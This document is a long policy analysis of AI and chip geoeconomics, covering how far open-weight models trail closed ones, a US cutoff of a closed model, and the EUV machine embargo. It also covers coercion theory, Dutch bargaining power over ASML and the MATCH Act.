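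The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on another index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A government that refused to use Chinese models would therefore fall back by about six months instead of three.

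A model from a few months ago would be good enough for most office work. It may not be enough for computer security, because defenders may face attackers with newer models, and open-weight models are further behind in that area.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Most open-weight models that AISI tested in 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. It may have since stopped narrowing. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, October 2026) found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's security index.

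*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed public test of a single open-weight model. UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it on 23 July, a few days before the model's weights came out.

They used two tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and tries to turn each into a working attack. It earns credit for intermediate stages, and the last stage is running any code it chooses on the target. The other test is the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step chain that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at it.

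| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws for which the model could run any code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of the previous open-weight leader but far behind the best American models. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer can't do. With safeguards on, those models would have refused some of these tasks, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them. A company that falls back from Fable 5 would therefore lose less in practice than an organisation that had Mythos 5 for defending critical systems. The simulated network also had no defenders,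 so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run company.

### If new open-weight models stop coming

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but a developer or government can withhold the next model, leaving the country with a fallback that becomes more outdated over time. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had no successor and closed models kept improving, its lag behind them would grow from 64 days at release to 429 days a year later.

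Woodward and Rogoyski relay a warning that the Chinese government might restrict the release of Chinese models if, for example, someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A developer can also hold back a particular skill. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which also makes the model a poorer fallback for defenders. Moonshot says the published version solves 81% of the problems in one security test instead of 90.5%.

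The United States could restrict Chinese models too. After reports in July 2026 that the US government was considering such restrictions, a group representing 179 founders and companies asked the government to regulate dangerous uses instead of the publication of models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a statement in favour of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite that week.

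An American ban would affect other countries because many hosts are American, and so is Hugging Face, the website where Moonshot publishes its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store their own copies of the weights and to have enough computing power to run them.

New open-weight models may also depend on closed ones. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* raises the possibility that Moonshot used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The indirect evidence is that Kimi K3 scored well on popular tests but poorly in security and mathematics. If Moonshot did use distillation, cutting off access to the best American models would also slow the development of the open-weight models a country would fall back on.

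### Training a national model

A country can train its own model more cheaply if it accepts one that is only as capable as models from a few years earlier. According to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. Over three years that is 4.5 halvings, which cut the requirement by a factor of about 23. Matching a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would therefore cost about $2 million in 2026, and cheaper hardware would lower this further.

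Keeping up with the leading developers takes a lot of money and electricity. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer on which a group of companies is building a national open-weight model, draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading developer's training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much. Most countries instead adapt an existing open-weight model to their language and needs, which costs a few million dollars.

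South Korea has come further than most countries in developing its own models. Its science ministry, cited by Brookings, counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The Korean models do not match the best from either country.

A country that trains its own models still depends on foreign hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. These will also need imported chips.

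In its index, CNAS found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of these partners were American. If four-fifths of the projects with foreign partners had an American one, American partners were involved in about 56% of all the projects tracked. CNAS concludes that building national data centres to escape American clouds mostly moves a country's dependence to another layer of American technology.

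Relying on American chips is risky, but less so than relying on remote access to a foreign model. A project that owns its chips can run the model it already has for years, even if it can't buy enough chips to train a better one.

### What Europe did about GPS

European governments have faced this choice before, with satellite navigation. The United States runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets anyone use it for free. Until May 2000, it deliberately limited the civilian signal's accuracy to about 100 metres, while its own forces had a more accurate signal. It then lifted that limit but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

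Two years later, EU governments approved money to develop Galileo, a European system. In 2007 the United States promised to build its future GPS satellites without the feature that had degraded the signal. Europe kept developing Galileo, which began its first services in 2016. Russia revived its own system and China built one. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three at tens of billions of dollars, and conclude that when one state controls a capability, even its friends build their own version, because they never fully believe that state's assurances.

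The order of events supports them, since Europe went ahead with Galileo even after American behaviour improved. But besides security, Europe wanted a space industry and a share of the market for navigation equipment. And the United States had never bound itself to keep the signal on over Europe. GPS therefore tests only promises that a president could withdraw, so it doesn't show whether a legal guarantee would have worked better.

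Copying a leading AI model is also a worse investment than copying GPS. Galileo's satellites provide positions about as good as those from GPS for many years, and a phone can use both systems at once. A national AI model falls behind within months unless the country keeps paying for new ones. European governments therefore have more reason to accept a good American guarantee of access for AI than they had for navigation, if they can get one.

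### Would binding American promises be enough?

Chavez wants the United States to bind itself to his proposed limits on cutting off trusted partners. Notice would normally be required, but a faster procedure would apply in narrowly defined emergencies. A complete cutoff would come only after milder steps, such as slowing the service or handing it over under supervision. In return, partners would have to meet security commitments.

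One proposal would start with the American AI Exports Program, through which the US government supports foreign purchases of American AI. Each deal would commit both the government and the companies. If the terms worked, Congress would put them into law.

The law matters because a president can revoke a predecessor's promise in a day. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. US officials have since given the United Arab Emirates an "ironclad" promise of continued access to American chips if it follows the agreed security rules. No statute prevents the US from breaking that promise, though doing so would be embarrassing.

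Even a law would need exceptions, and these are the weakest part of the proposal. The US government won't give up the power to act in an emergency, and its officials would probably decide what counts as one. In June they could have cited the jailbreak as an emergency. Review by an outside body would make the guarantee more credible, and it has some precedent. After the *New York Times* revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT, the United States eventually accepted European oversight of its requests.

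American officials have also considered using pressure to discourage duplication. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The letter says members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters reported the draft in August 2026 but couldn't establish whether the department would send it. Such a letter would give allies another reason to want their own system.

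A statute with outside review would probably prevent some duplication, especially for routine government work, where an American cloud is convenient and the main worry is an arbitrary cutoff. It would reassure governments less about hospitals, power grids and armed forces, where a single exception to the guarantee could do great harm. Even a government that trusted the guarantee would be sensible to keep an open-weight model on its own computers for these uses, since a basic system costs far less than trying to match the leading developers.

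## Which kind of control works sooner, lasts longer and makes the more believable threat?

The cutoff of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, while the Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China has lasted seven years. A fair comparison depends on what each control achieves that the other could not, and on what would have happened without either. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) takes this standard from the political scientist David Baldwin, who thought full compliance was a poor test because targets almost never comply in full.

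| | Ending access to a closed model | Withholding new lithography machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Small effect in the first year, large after two or three |
| Duration | Full loss until users switch, then a smaller one | Until someone builds an equivalent machine, probably many years for EUV |
| Precision | Good for a known account, poor for a nationality | Good for a factory, poor for the factory's customers |
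| Reversibility | Access can return within a day | Deliveries can resume, but the factory stays behind for years |
| Cost to the sender | The developer loses sales at once | About €240 million in sales per EUV machine, unless another customer takes it |
| Damage to trust | Spreads to every foreign user who could be next | Falls mainly on a few chipmakers and their governments |

### How fast an embargo on machines takes effect

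An embargo costs a chipmaker the difference between the machines it has and the machines it would otherwise have had. If N machines are in place when deliveries stop, and D more would have arrived since then:

shortfall = D / (N + D)

With steady deliveries of f machines a year, D after t years is simply f × t.

The extreme case is a worldwide stop to deliveries of EUV machines. In spring 2026, 314 of ASML's EUV machines were in use. If chipmakers would otherwise have received 70 more each year, a stop would leave them with 314 machines instead of 384 after one year, or 18% fewer.

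ASML is growing faster than that, so a more current estimate starts with about 360 machines at the end of 2026. This is the 314 plus most of the roughly 65 that ASML expected to deliver that year. Its plans imply about 85 more in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and the table assumes another 110 in 2029. The last column assumes that ASML also stops servicing its machines and, using an invented failure rate, that a fifth of those still working fail each year.

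| Years after deliveries stop | Shortfall: 314 machines, 70 more a year | Shortfall: 360 machines, ASML's planned growth | Same growth, and a fifth of machines fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 19% | 35% |
| 2 | 31% | 35% | 58% |
| 3 | 40% | 46% | 72% |

If their existing EUV machines kept working, chipmakers that couldn't buy new ones would still make as many chips as they do now, and would only miss the growth they had planned. The blog post *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* says that an EU ban on exporting EUV machines would not stop chip production immediately but would inevitably do so over time. But a ban on new machines alone would stop production only if the existing ones broke down, and the post's author admits to not knowing how much maintenance they need.

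China's position is different because it had no EUV machines when the ban began, so N is zero and the formula gives a 100% shortfall from the first missed delivery. The same embargo would take years to do comparable harm to Taiwan.

Counting machines also leaves out how much each one can do. ASML's *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* says the newest standard model gives customers higher wafer capacity. If the 360 older machines average 160 wafers an hour (a made-up figure) and the 85 new ones would have printed 230, the shortfall after one year is 25%, compared with 19% by machine count.

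An embargo that still allowed upgrades, however, would be somewhat weaker than the table suggests, because upgrades raise the output of existing machines. According to a machine-made summary of an ASML results call (業績會第一現場, 2026, *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播*), an upgraded machine of the current model processes 230 wafers an hour, about 5% more than before. Chipmakers are keen to buy such improvements. Tom's Hardware reports that servicing and upgrades brought ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about €400 million more than it had forecast.

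Chipmakers could also use their EUV machines for AI chips instead of phone chips, so phone makers might run short first. The shortage would not be immediate. Heise's *Lithography systems* notes that chips from a new production line take over a year to reach shops after a machine is delivered. A missed delivery in 2027 would therefore mostly reduce chip supply in 2028 or later.

### How fast users recover from a model cutoff

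Suppose a company loses access to a closed model and needs ten days to switch to another that is 90% as useful. In the first year it loses all of the old model's value for ten days and a tenth of it for the other 355, or about 12% overall. In the second year it loses 10%. With ASML's planned growth, the machine shortfall averages about 10% over the first year and 28% over the second. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to judge which control does more harm, but the company's loss shrinks after ten days while the chipmakers' shortfall keeps growing.

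Some users can clearly switch models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers are not typical.

Ten days is also too long for some users. An army that loses intelligence during an attack can't make up for it later with a good substitute.

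### Substitute models need chips

Someone who subscribes to a closed model also pays to use the chips that run it. A cutoff takes away both, but downloading an open-weight model replaces only the model.

A government's requests might keep 10,000 chips busy in American data centres when it has only 2,000 chips at home. If it is cut off and downloads a Chinese model that needs as much computing power per answer, it can handle a fifth of its old requests. It would presumably keep the most valuable ones, so it would lose less than 80% of the benefit, but far more than the company in the earlier example.

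To recover the rest, it needs 8,000 more chips. It could rent them from an American cloud company or buy them from Nvidia, but Washington could order the cloud company to stop too, and could refuse Nvidia an export licence. Control over hardware therefore determines how far a country can recover from a model cutoff.

Ending access to models is much more effective if the US government has already restricted chips, because the target then has little to fall back on. If access ends first, the target can expect chip restrictions to follow and buy chips while they are still for sale. A later export ban cannot take back chips that have already been delivered.

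Lithography is one step further up the supply chain from the user. Withholding new machines would not affect the 2,000 chips the government already has, but over several years it would make additional chips scarcer.

### What makes a threat believable?

A target gives in only if it would lose less by complying than by accepting the punishment. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, call this the participation constraint. The size of the threatened loss therefore limits what the sender can demand. A government that would lose very little by switching models will not change its foreign policy to keep the old one.

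They model a small country that makes its final goods from imported inputs. If a sender cuts off some of those inputs, the country loses:

loss = β / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to the inputs it loses, and σ measures how easily it can replace them with others. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, describes how output grows as the country uses more inputs. The loss is measured in log consumption, so small values are roughly percentage losses.

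With β at 0.9 and the lost inputs at 2% of spending, consumption falls by less than half a percent if σ is 5 and by about 17% if σ is 1.1. If σ is 1 or below, the country can't produce anything without the missing inputs. Closed models for office work are probably among the easiest inputs to replace, and EUV machines among the hardest. However, the formula describes regular purchases and does not account for machines that keep working after deliveries stop, so it can be used to estimate how serious a loss could become but not when it would happen.

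Having a second supplier can greatly reduce the loss from a cutoff. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that a sender's power rises disproportionately as it comes to control the whole supply of an input. Because the formula is logarithmic, raising the share a sender can cut off from 90% to 99% adds as much to the loss as raising it from zero to 90%. A company can get much of the benefit of a second supplier by keeping an account with another AI developer, but chipmakers have no second supplier of EUV machines.

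Even a threat of serious harm may not be believable if carrying it out would also hurt the sender. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of the theory of threats during the Cold War, studied how a sender could commit itself to a punishment it would rather not carry out. One way is to accept some harm to itself now, which shows others that it may do so again. A government that deals with many countries also has a reputation to protect, because if it fails to punish one target, others will expect the same treatment.

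A threat to withhold an EUV machine is quite believable against a small customer, because ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028 and can sell the machine to the next chipmaker in the queue. Without another buyer, ASML would forgo about €240 million in revenue, the average for the 17 machines that brought in €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The threat is much less believable against TSMC. LaPedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst's estimate that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 EUV machines ASML makes in 2027. Other chipmakers would struggle to find room for that many at short notice. TSMC also makes most of the world's AI chips, so any government that stopped TSMC's machines would hurt its own companies and allies.

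The June 2026 cutoff made future American threats against users of closed models more believable. The US government had shown that it would stop a leading American company from selling its best product, but not that it would accept the same cost to win a concession from an ally.

### Getting a target to act

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tries to stop someone from doing something, from compellence, which tries to make someone do something. A sender that wants to compel often has to start the punishment and continue it until the target gives in. The target also has to believe that the punishment will stop once it does.

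Cutting off remote access suits compellence because the sender can restore it quickly, as the United States promised to do with intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025.

The target has less to gain by giving in to an embargo on machines than to a cutoff of remote access. After a two-year worldwide halt in deliveries, chipmakers would be missing about 195 machines, and ASML could not deliver them all at once if the target gave in. By then the target may also have spent heavily on its own machines and be reluctant to abandon them. Something similar has happened with chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that after Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government discouraged its AI developers from buying it, to push them towards Chinese chips.

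Physical supply is therefore better suited to deterrence, in which the sender hopes never to carry out the threat, and to denial.

### Threatening several things at once

A sender can get around some of these limits by combining threats. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, argue that a dominant country's power comes from coordinating punishments across many economic relationships, so that a company that misbehaves in one loses all of them.

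In their model, suppliers worry that a buyer will take goods without paying. For example, a buyer could gain 8 by cheating supplier A and lose only 5 in future trade, so A refuses to deal with it. Cheating supplier B would gain the buyer 2 but lose it 10 in future trade, so B is willing to deal. If a government gets both suppliers to cut off anyone who cheats either of them, the buyer would gain 10 by cheating both but lose 15 in future trade, so A can safely deal with it too.

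This arrangement leaves the buyer better off, so the government can demand something in return. The buyer will agree as long as it gives up less than it gained. So a dominant country's power comes partly from the trade it makes possible, not just from the harm it can do. The paper also has an extension in which the government threatens to cut off buyers who refuse its terms, which is closer to what people fear in AI.

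The United States could make access to closed models, cloud services and chips depend on the same conduct. A country that lost all three at once could not run an open-weight model on rented American computers or buy its own American chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 partly did this by covering both chips and model weights. Clayton and his co-authors cite the rule as an example of a threat not to sell.

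A combined threat costs the sender more because many companies lose business instead of one. It also gives other countries a reason to avoid all three American products.

### Allies and adversaries

Concessions also depend on the relations the target expects to have with the sender in future. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) compares two cases from the early 1990s. UN sanctions after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq kept all of Kuwait until a coalition drove its army out. The United States refused Israel $10 billion in loan guarantees unless it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir would not agree, and lost the election of June 1992. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms that August.

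Drezner attributes the difference to how many future disputes each target expects. An adversary expects more and fears that giving in now will weaken its position in the next one. An ally expects fewer, so it pays more attention to the immediate harm.

| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose much more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
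| Target would lose only slightly more | Sender makes no threat | Minor concessions |

An earlier article, *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998), reports that statistical tests strongly support this model. But part of the result comes from which threats senders make. According to the model, a sender threatens an ally only if the ally has much more to lose, so the sender had a good chance in the observed cases. These cases are therefore weak evidence of whether an ally would give up something vital. The Israeli case was also mild coercion, because the United States withheld a new benefit instead of taking away an existing one.

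American closed models matter more to allies than to China, which has strong models of its own. If Drezner is right, threats to cut off access would therefore fall mostly on countries inclined to make concessions. The Ukrainian case is consistent with this, although Ukraine was under several other kinds of pressure at the time. Controls on machines have mainly targeted China, from which Drezner would expect fewer concessions. Seven years of the EUV ban have produced no known Chinese concession, but the ban was meant to deny China the machines, and no one publicly offered to lift it in return for anything.

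### The cost in trust

The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. By the next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government had published an open model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

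Graylin and Rosenwasser say all three were responses to American policy. The models themselves can't have been, because competitive models take too long to train. The order may have affected when the developers released them and how they advertised them. Sakana, at least, evidently thought customers were worried about a cutoff. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say the loss of trust will be hard to repair, but they don't give figures for how many customers left.

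Trust matters because targets prepare for threats. In the 2025 paper by Clayton and colleagues, companies that expect a cutoff move some production home before it happens, which weakens the country making the threat. Offering a benefit prompts less of this preparation, because a target that refuses is no worse off than before. This is an argument for rewarding cooperative allies with early access to new models instead of threatening the access they already have. The distinction may not last, though, because an ally that comes to rely on early access will see losing it as a punishment.

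### Do export controls need a physical chokepoint?

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Officials can check a machine's serial number and visit the buyer to confirm that it is where it should be. They have nothing comparable to inspect when a model runs on a server. Even if the developer could identify foreign users, an American could forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

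These are good reasons to doubt that the government can cut off only foreigners, but the June order did cut them off, along with everyone else.

A company that knows its customers can also target a control precisely without a physical chokepoint. Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, lost access to his email, and no inspection was needed. The customer vetting that leading developers have reportedly accepted since June should also help. Someone with access could still forward answers to a customer who has been cut off, but this would work much better for a spy than for a bank with thousands of employees.

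A physical product does not guarantee control, as the smuggling of AI chips shows. A government needs a company that can recognise the target and refuse to supply it. ASML can do both, while the developer of a closed model can always refuse but may not recognise the target. R Street's claim holds best for downloaded open-weight models, because only the hardware can still be withheld.

### Are slow controls useless in a crisis?

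In a crisis that lasts a month, stopping the supply of new EUV machines would have almost no direct effect, because chipmakers would miss only about seven machines, or 2% of the number they expected to have. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would work faster, and the remote switch that ASML reportedly has for its machines in Taiwan would work immediately. Both measures also depend on control over hardware, so some physical controls can work quickly.

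A slow control can also influence decisions long before it causes a shortage. Chipmakers plan factories years ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that some of ASML's customers already want to order machines for 2030. If a company is about to build a factory for machines due in 2029 and believes a threat to withhold them, it may cancel the factory or press its government to settle the dispute.

It also matters whether the loss comes before the target can find a replacement. Under ASML's current plans, a worldwide embargo on new machines would leave chipmakers more than a third short after two years, and a new manufacturer would probably need far longer to build an EUV machine. A model cutoff takes effect immediately, but many users can find a substitute within weeks. An embargo is therefore of little use to a government that needs an answer this week, but it may be stronger than a model cutoff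 in a dispute lasting years.

The US government would have to maintain the embargo for years, whatever its companies and voters think. Targets have reason to doubt that it would. In 2025 it gave up its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China after about three months. The Dutch ban on exporting EUV machines to China, by contrast, has survived several changes of government.

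## Do allies that control a physical input gain bargaining power?

The Netherlands banned the sale of EUV machines to China at the urging of the United States. According to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, the Netherlands approved an export licence for China in 2018, and the United States objected. The Dutch government withdrew the licence the next year. If ASML's monopoly gives the Netherlands bargaining power, the Dutch should be able to refuse such requests or get something valuable for granting them.

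### The case for yes

The Brussels think tank Bruegel wants Europe to pursue "sovereignty through indispensability", which means controlling things that other countries can't do without instead of making everything at home. In *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), Bruegel expects this to bring three benefits. Europe would have a say in what other powers do, since American controls on lithography need Dutch cooperation. It could threaten to retaliate if someone cut off its own supplies. And countries that need European machines would have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied. Japan's economic security strategy already uses the same idea, and ECFR's *Chips on the menu* recommends it as a model for Europe.

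Umair Ghori, who teaches trade law at Bond University in Australia, argues in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that if the Dutch softened their export controls, or even hinted that they might, China would gain breathing space and the United States would lose one of its few effective tools. The Dutch leverage he describes comes from the threat of selling to China rather than of withholding supplies from the United States.

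Europe 2031, a widely read scenario by a group of AI researchers, is much gloomier. In the scenario, ASML is Europe's only remaining source of leverage by 2031. The White House, worried that Europe is drifting towards China, decides it needs direct control of the company and issues an ultimatum. Europe has only terrible options, one of which is to become an American protectorate.

The Europe 2031 scenario rules out some of Europe's options by assumption, and a scenario isn't evidence in any case. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, points out that Washington and Beijing ban open-weight models in the story, which removes Europe's main fallback. But the scenario does raise a problem for the idea that being indispensable gives an ally bargaining power, because a stronger country has a reason to take control of something it can't do without.

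### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

US export law mainly covers goods that are in the United States or were made there. Two rules extend it to goods that foreigners make abroad.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product normally comes under US law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. BIS, the US export control office, can lower the threshold to zero for a particular product. Suppose a Dutch machine worth €60 million contains one controlled American sensor worth €600, or 0.001% of the total. The machine would not come under US law at the 25% threshold, but its maker would need an American licence if the threshold were zero.

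The foreign direct product rule depends on how the product was made, so it can apply even to a product without any American parts. It works like this:

1. BIS lists certain American technology or software.
2. The exporter checks whether its product is the direct product of anything on the list. A product also counts if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of listed technology.
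3. The exporter checks whether the product is going to a country, company or use that the rule names.
4. If both answers are yes, the exporter needs a BIS licence, even if the product never comes near the United States.
5. An exporter that ships without a licence risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its own American supplies.

BIS showed how powerful the foreign direct product rule was in 2020, when it aimed a version of it at Huawei. TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, but the rule covered them because TSMC uses American equipment, so it stopped making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers.

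### The negotiations of 2022–24

The United States and the Netherlands negotiated for two years over immersion DUV machines, which China could still buy. The dates come from Dylan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and asks allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises immersion machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte; the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
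| June 2023 | The Netherlands announces licensing for the most advanced immersion machines |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licences for shipments to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The US sets a zero de minimis threshold for some older immersion machines |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the more advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands brings the older machines under its own licensing |
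| December 2024 | The US issues new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment |

The October 2023 rule required ASML to get American permission to ship certain Dutch machines to China. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, which relays Reuters, says ASML struggled to get licences in both countries, and Dutch members of parliament asked what the rule meant for national sovereignty. A year later the Dutch government took back the licensing of these machines by adopting the American wording and agreeing to decide licences the way Washington wanted.

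The December 2024 rules followed the same pattern. They covered ASML machines re-exported from other countries, but BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

### What former officials said

Dylan wanted to know whether ASML had given the Dutch any leverage in these talks, and spent a few weeks interviewing senior former officials from both governments. *Challenges to Chokepoints* previews a longer paper on the results.

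Some of the evidence suggests that these allies have leverage. The United States restricted its own companies first, and Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, called this a "down payment" to show allies that America would share the cost. The Dutch controls came months after the deal with Washington, and ASML kept shipping machines to China for months after that. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell China that it had no choice.

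Dylan finds most of this unconvincing. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the restrictions to hurt Chinese chipmaking. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, so the Dutch didn't win the delay by holding out. The Dutch also revoked some of the licences soon after American officials found out about the shipments.

The Dutch government and ASML did not always agree either. A government needs to know what a company is doing if it wants to bargain with the company's products, but the Dutch government was surprised by how many machines ASML had sold to China. Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023.

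Former American officials told Dylan that they could easily have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

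The finding from the interviews with former officials is the most useful in the study, but it has limits. The officials may prefer to remember their restraint as a matter of principle, and few would volunteer that they had feared the Netherlands. The Dutch don't seem to have threatened anything, so the interviews can't show how Washington would have reacted to a threat. They also cover a single administration that cared a lot about alliances. The Dutch benefited from its restraint because they were an ally, and that benefit could disappear with a change of president.

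Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage over a leading power only if it meets three conditions:

- **No easy substitute.** It controls an input that the leading power can't readily replace.
- **A favourable balance of costs.** Losing the input would hurt the leading power more than withholding it would hurt the middle power.
- **Endurance.** It can withstand the leading power's retaliation for long enough, whether that falls on the same industry or on something else, such as finance or defence.

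The Netherlands clearly meets the condition on substitutes, because nobody else can make an EUV machine. It is harder to judge which side would lose more, because ASML would lose sales as soon as it stopped deliveries, while American chip designers' losses would grow each year as the shortage worsened.

The main problem for the Dutch would be holding out long enough for an embargo to work. If EUV deliveries stopped worldwide, chipmakers would be only about a fifth short of machines after one year, so the embargo would take a year or two to do serious harm, while American retaliation could start the next day.

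### ASML's American parts

ASML is a Dutch company that relies on American technology. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy because the technology grew out of American research. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary in San Jose develops the tools that check EUV-printed wafers for defects. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The chips in its machines come from designers who use American software.

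ASML also has no home market to rely on. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, notes that less than 1% of its 2025 revenue came from Europe. He thinks it would be far harder for the Netherlands to replace American markets and parts than for the United States to do without Dutch consent.

Ghori's threat is weaker than it looks because ASML's machines contain American parts, which give Washington a way to block their sale to China. If the Dutch government relaxed its controls, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require American licences for the same machines, as it did in 2023.

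US controls on parts for ASML's machines would be much less useful if the Netherlands refused to supply American companies or their chipmakers. The US government could stop Cymer from shipping light sources, but then ASML couldn't finish any EUV machines and the shortage would get worse. Washington would have to apply pressure elsewhere, such as through Dutch banks' access to dollars or American support for Dutch defence. So refusing machines to America's suppliers is the more powerful Dutch threat, but also the one a Dutch government is least likely to carry out. One of Dylan's interviewees said carrying it out would take a tolerance for risk that the Dutch have never shown.

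### What the MATCH Act would require of allies

Congress is now trying to make the American threat automatic. The Match Act, one of the three chip bills attached to the annual defence bill, is formally the U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The version introduced in April 2026 set out the following procedure:

1. Within 60 days, American officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the law covers. The equipment has to include every immersion DUV machine, however inaccurate.
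2. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask allies that make such equipment to ban its sale to China, and to refuse licences for exporting to the listed factories or servicing their machines.
3. After 150 days, the officials either certify that every ally has complied or name those that haven't. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. For any ally on the list, the United States imposes the controls itself.
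5. If the ally later adopts them, Washington can lift its own. If the ally then weakens them, Washington has to bring them back.

The bill would give BIS very wide jurisdiction over foreign products. It covers those with any controlled American content and those containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which probably includes every modern lithography machine.

Supporters of the MATCH Act say it would close a gap that China has exploited. American toolmakers cannot legally service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) claims that if this servicing ended, the machines Huawei relies on could become obsolete within a few years.

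The bill would affect some allies more than others. An early amendment dropped cryogenic etch tools, which are made by Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, this left DUV lithography as the only equipment under a nationwide ban, so the ban would fall mostly on ASML. The April text also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which would protect the plants that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run there.

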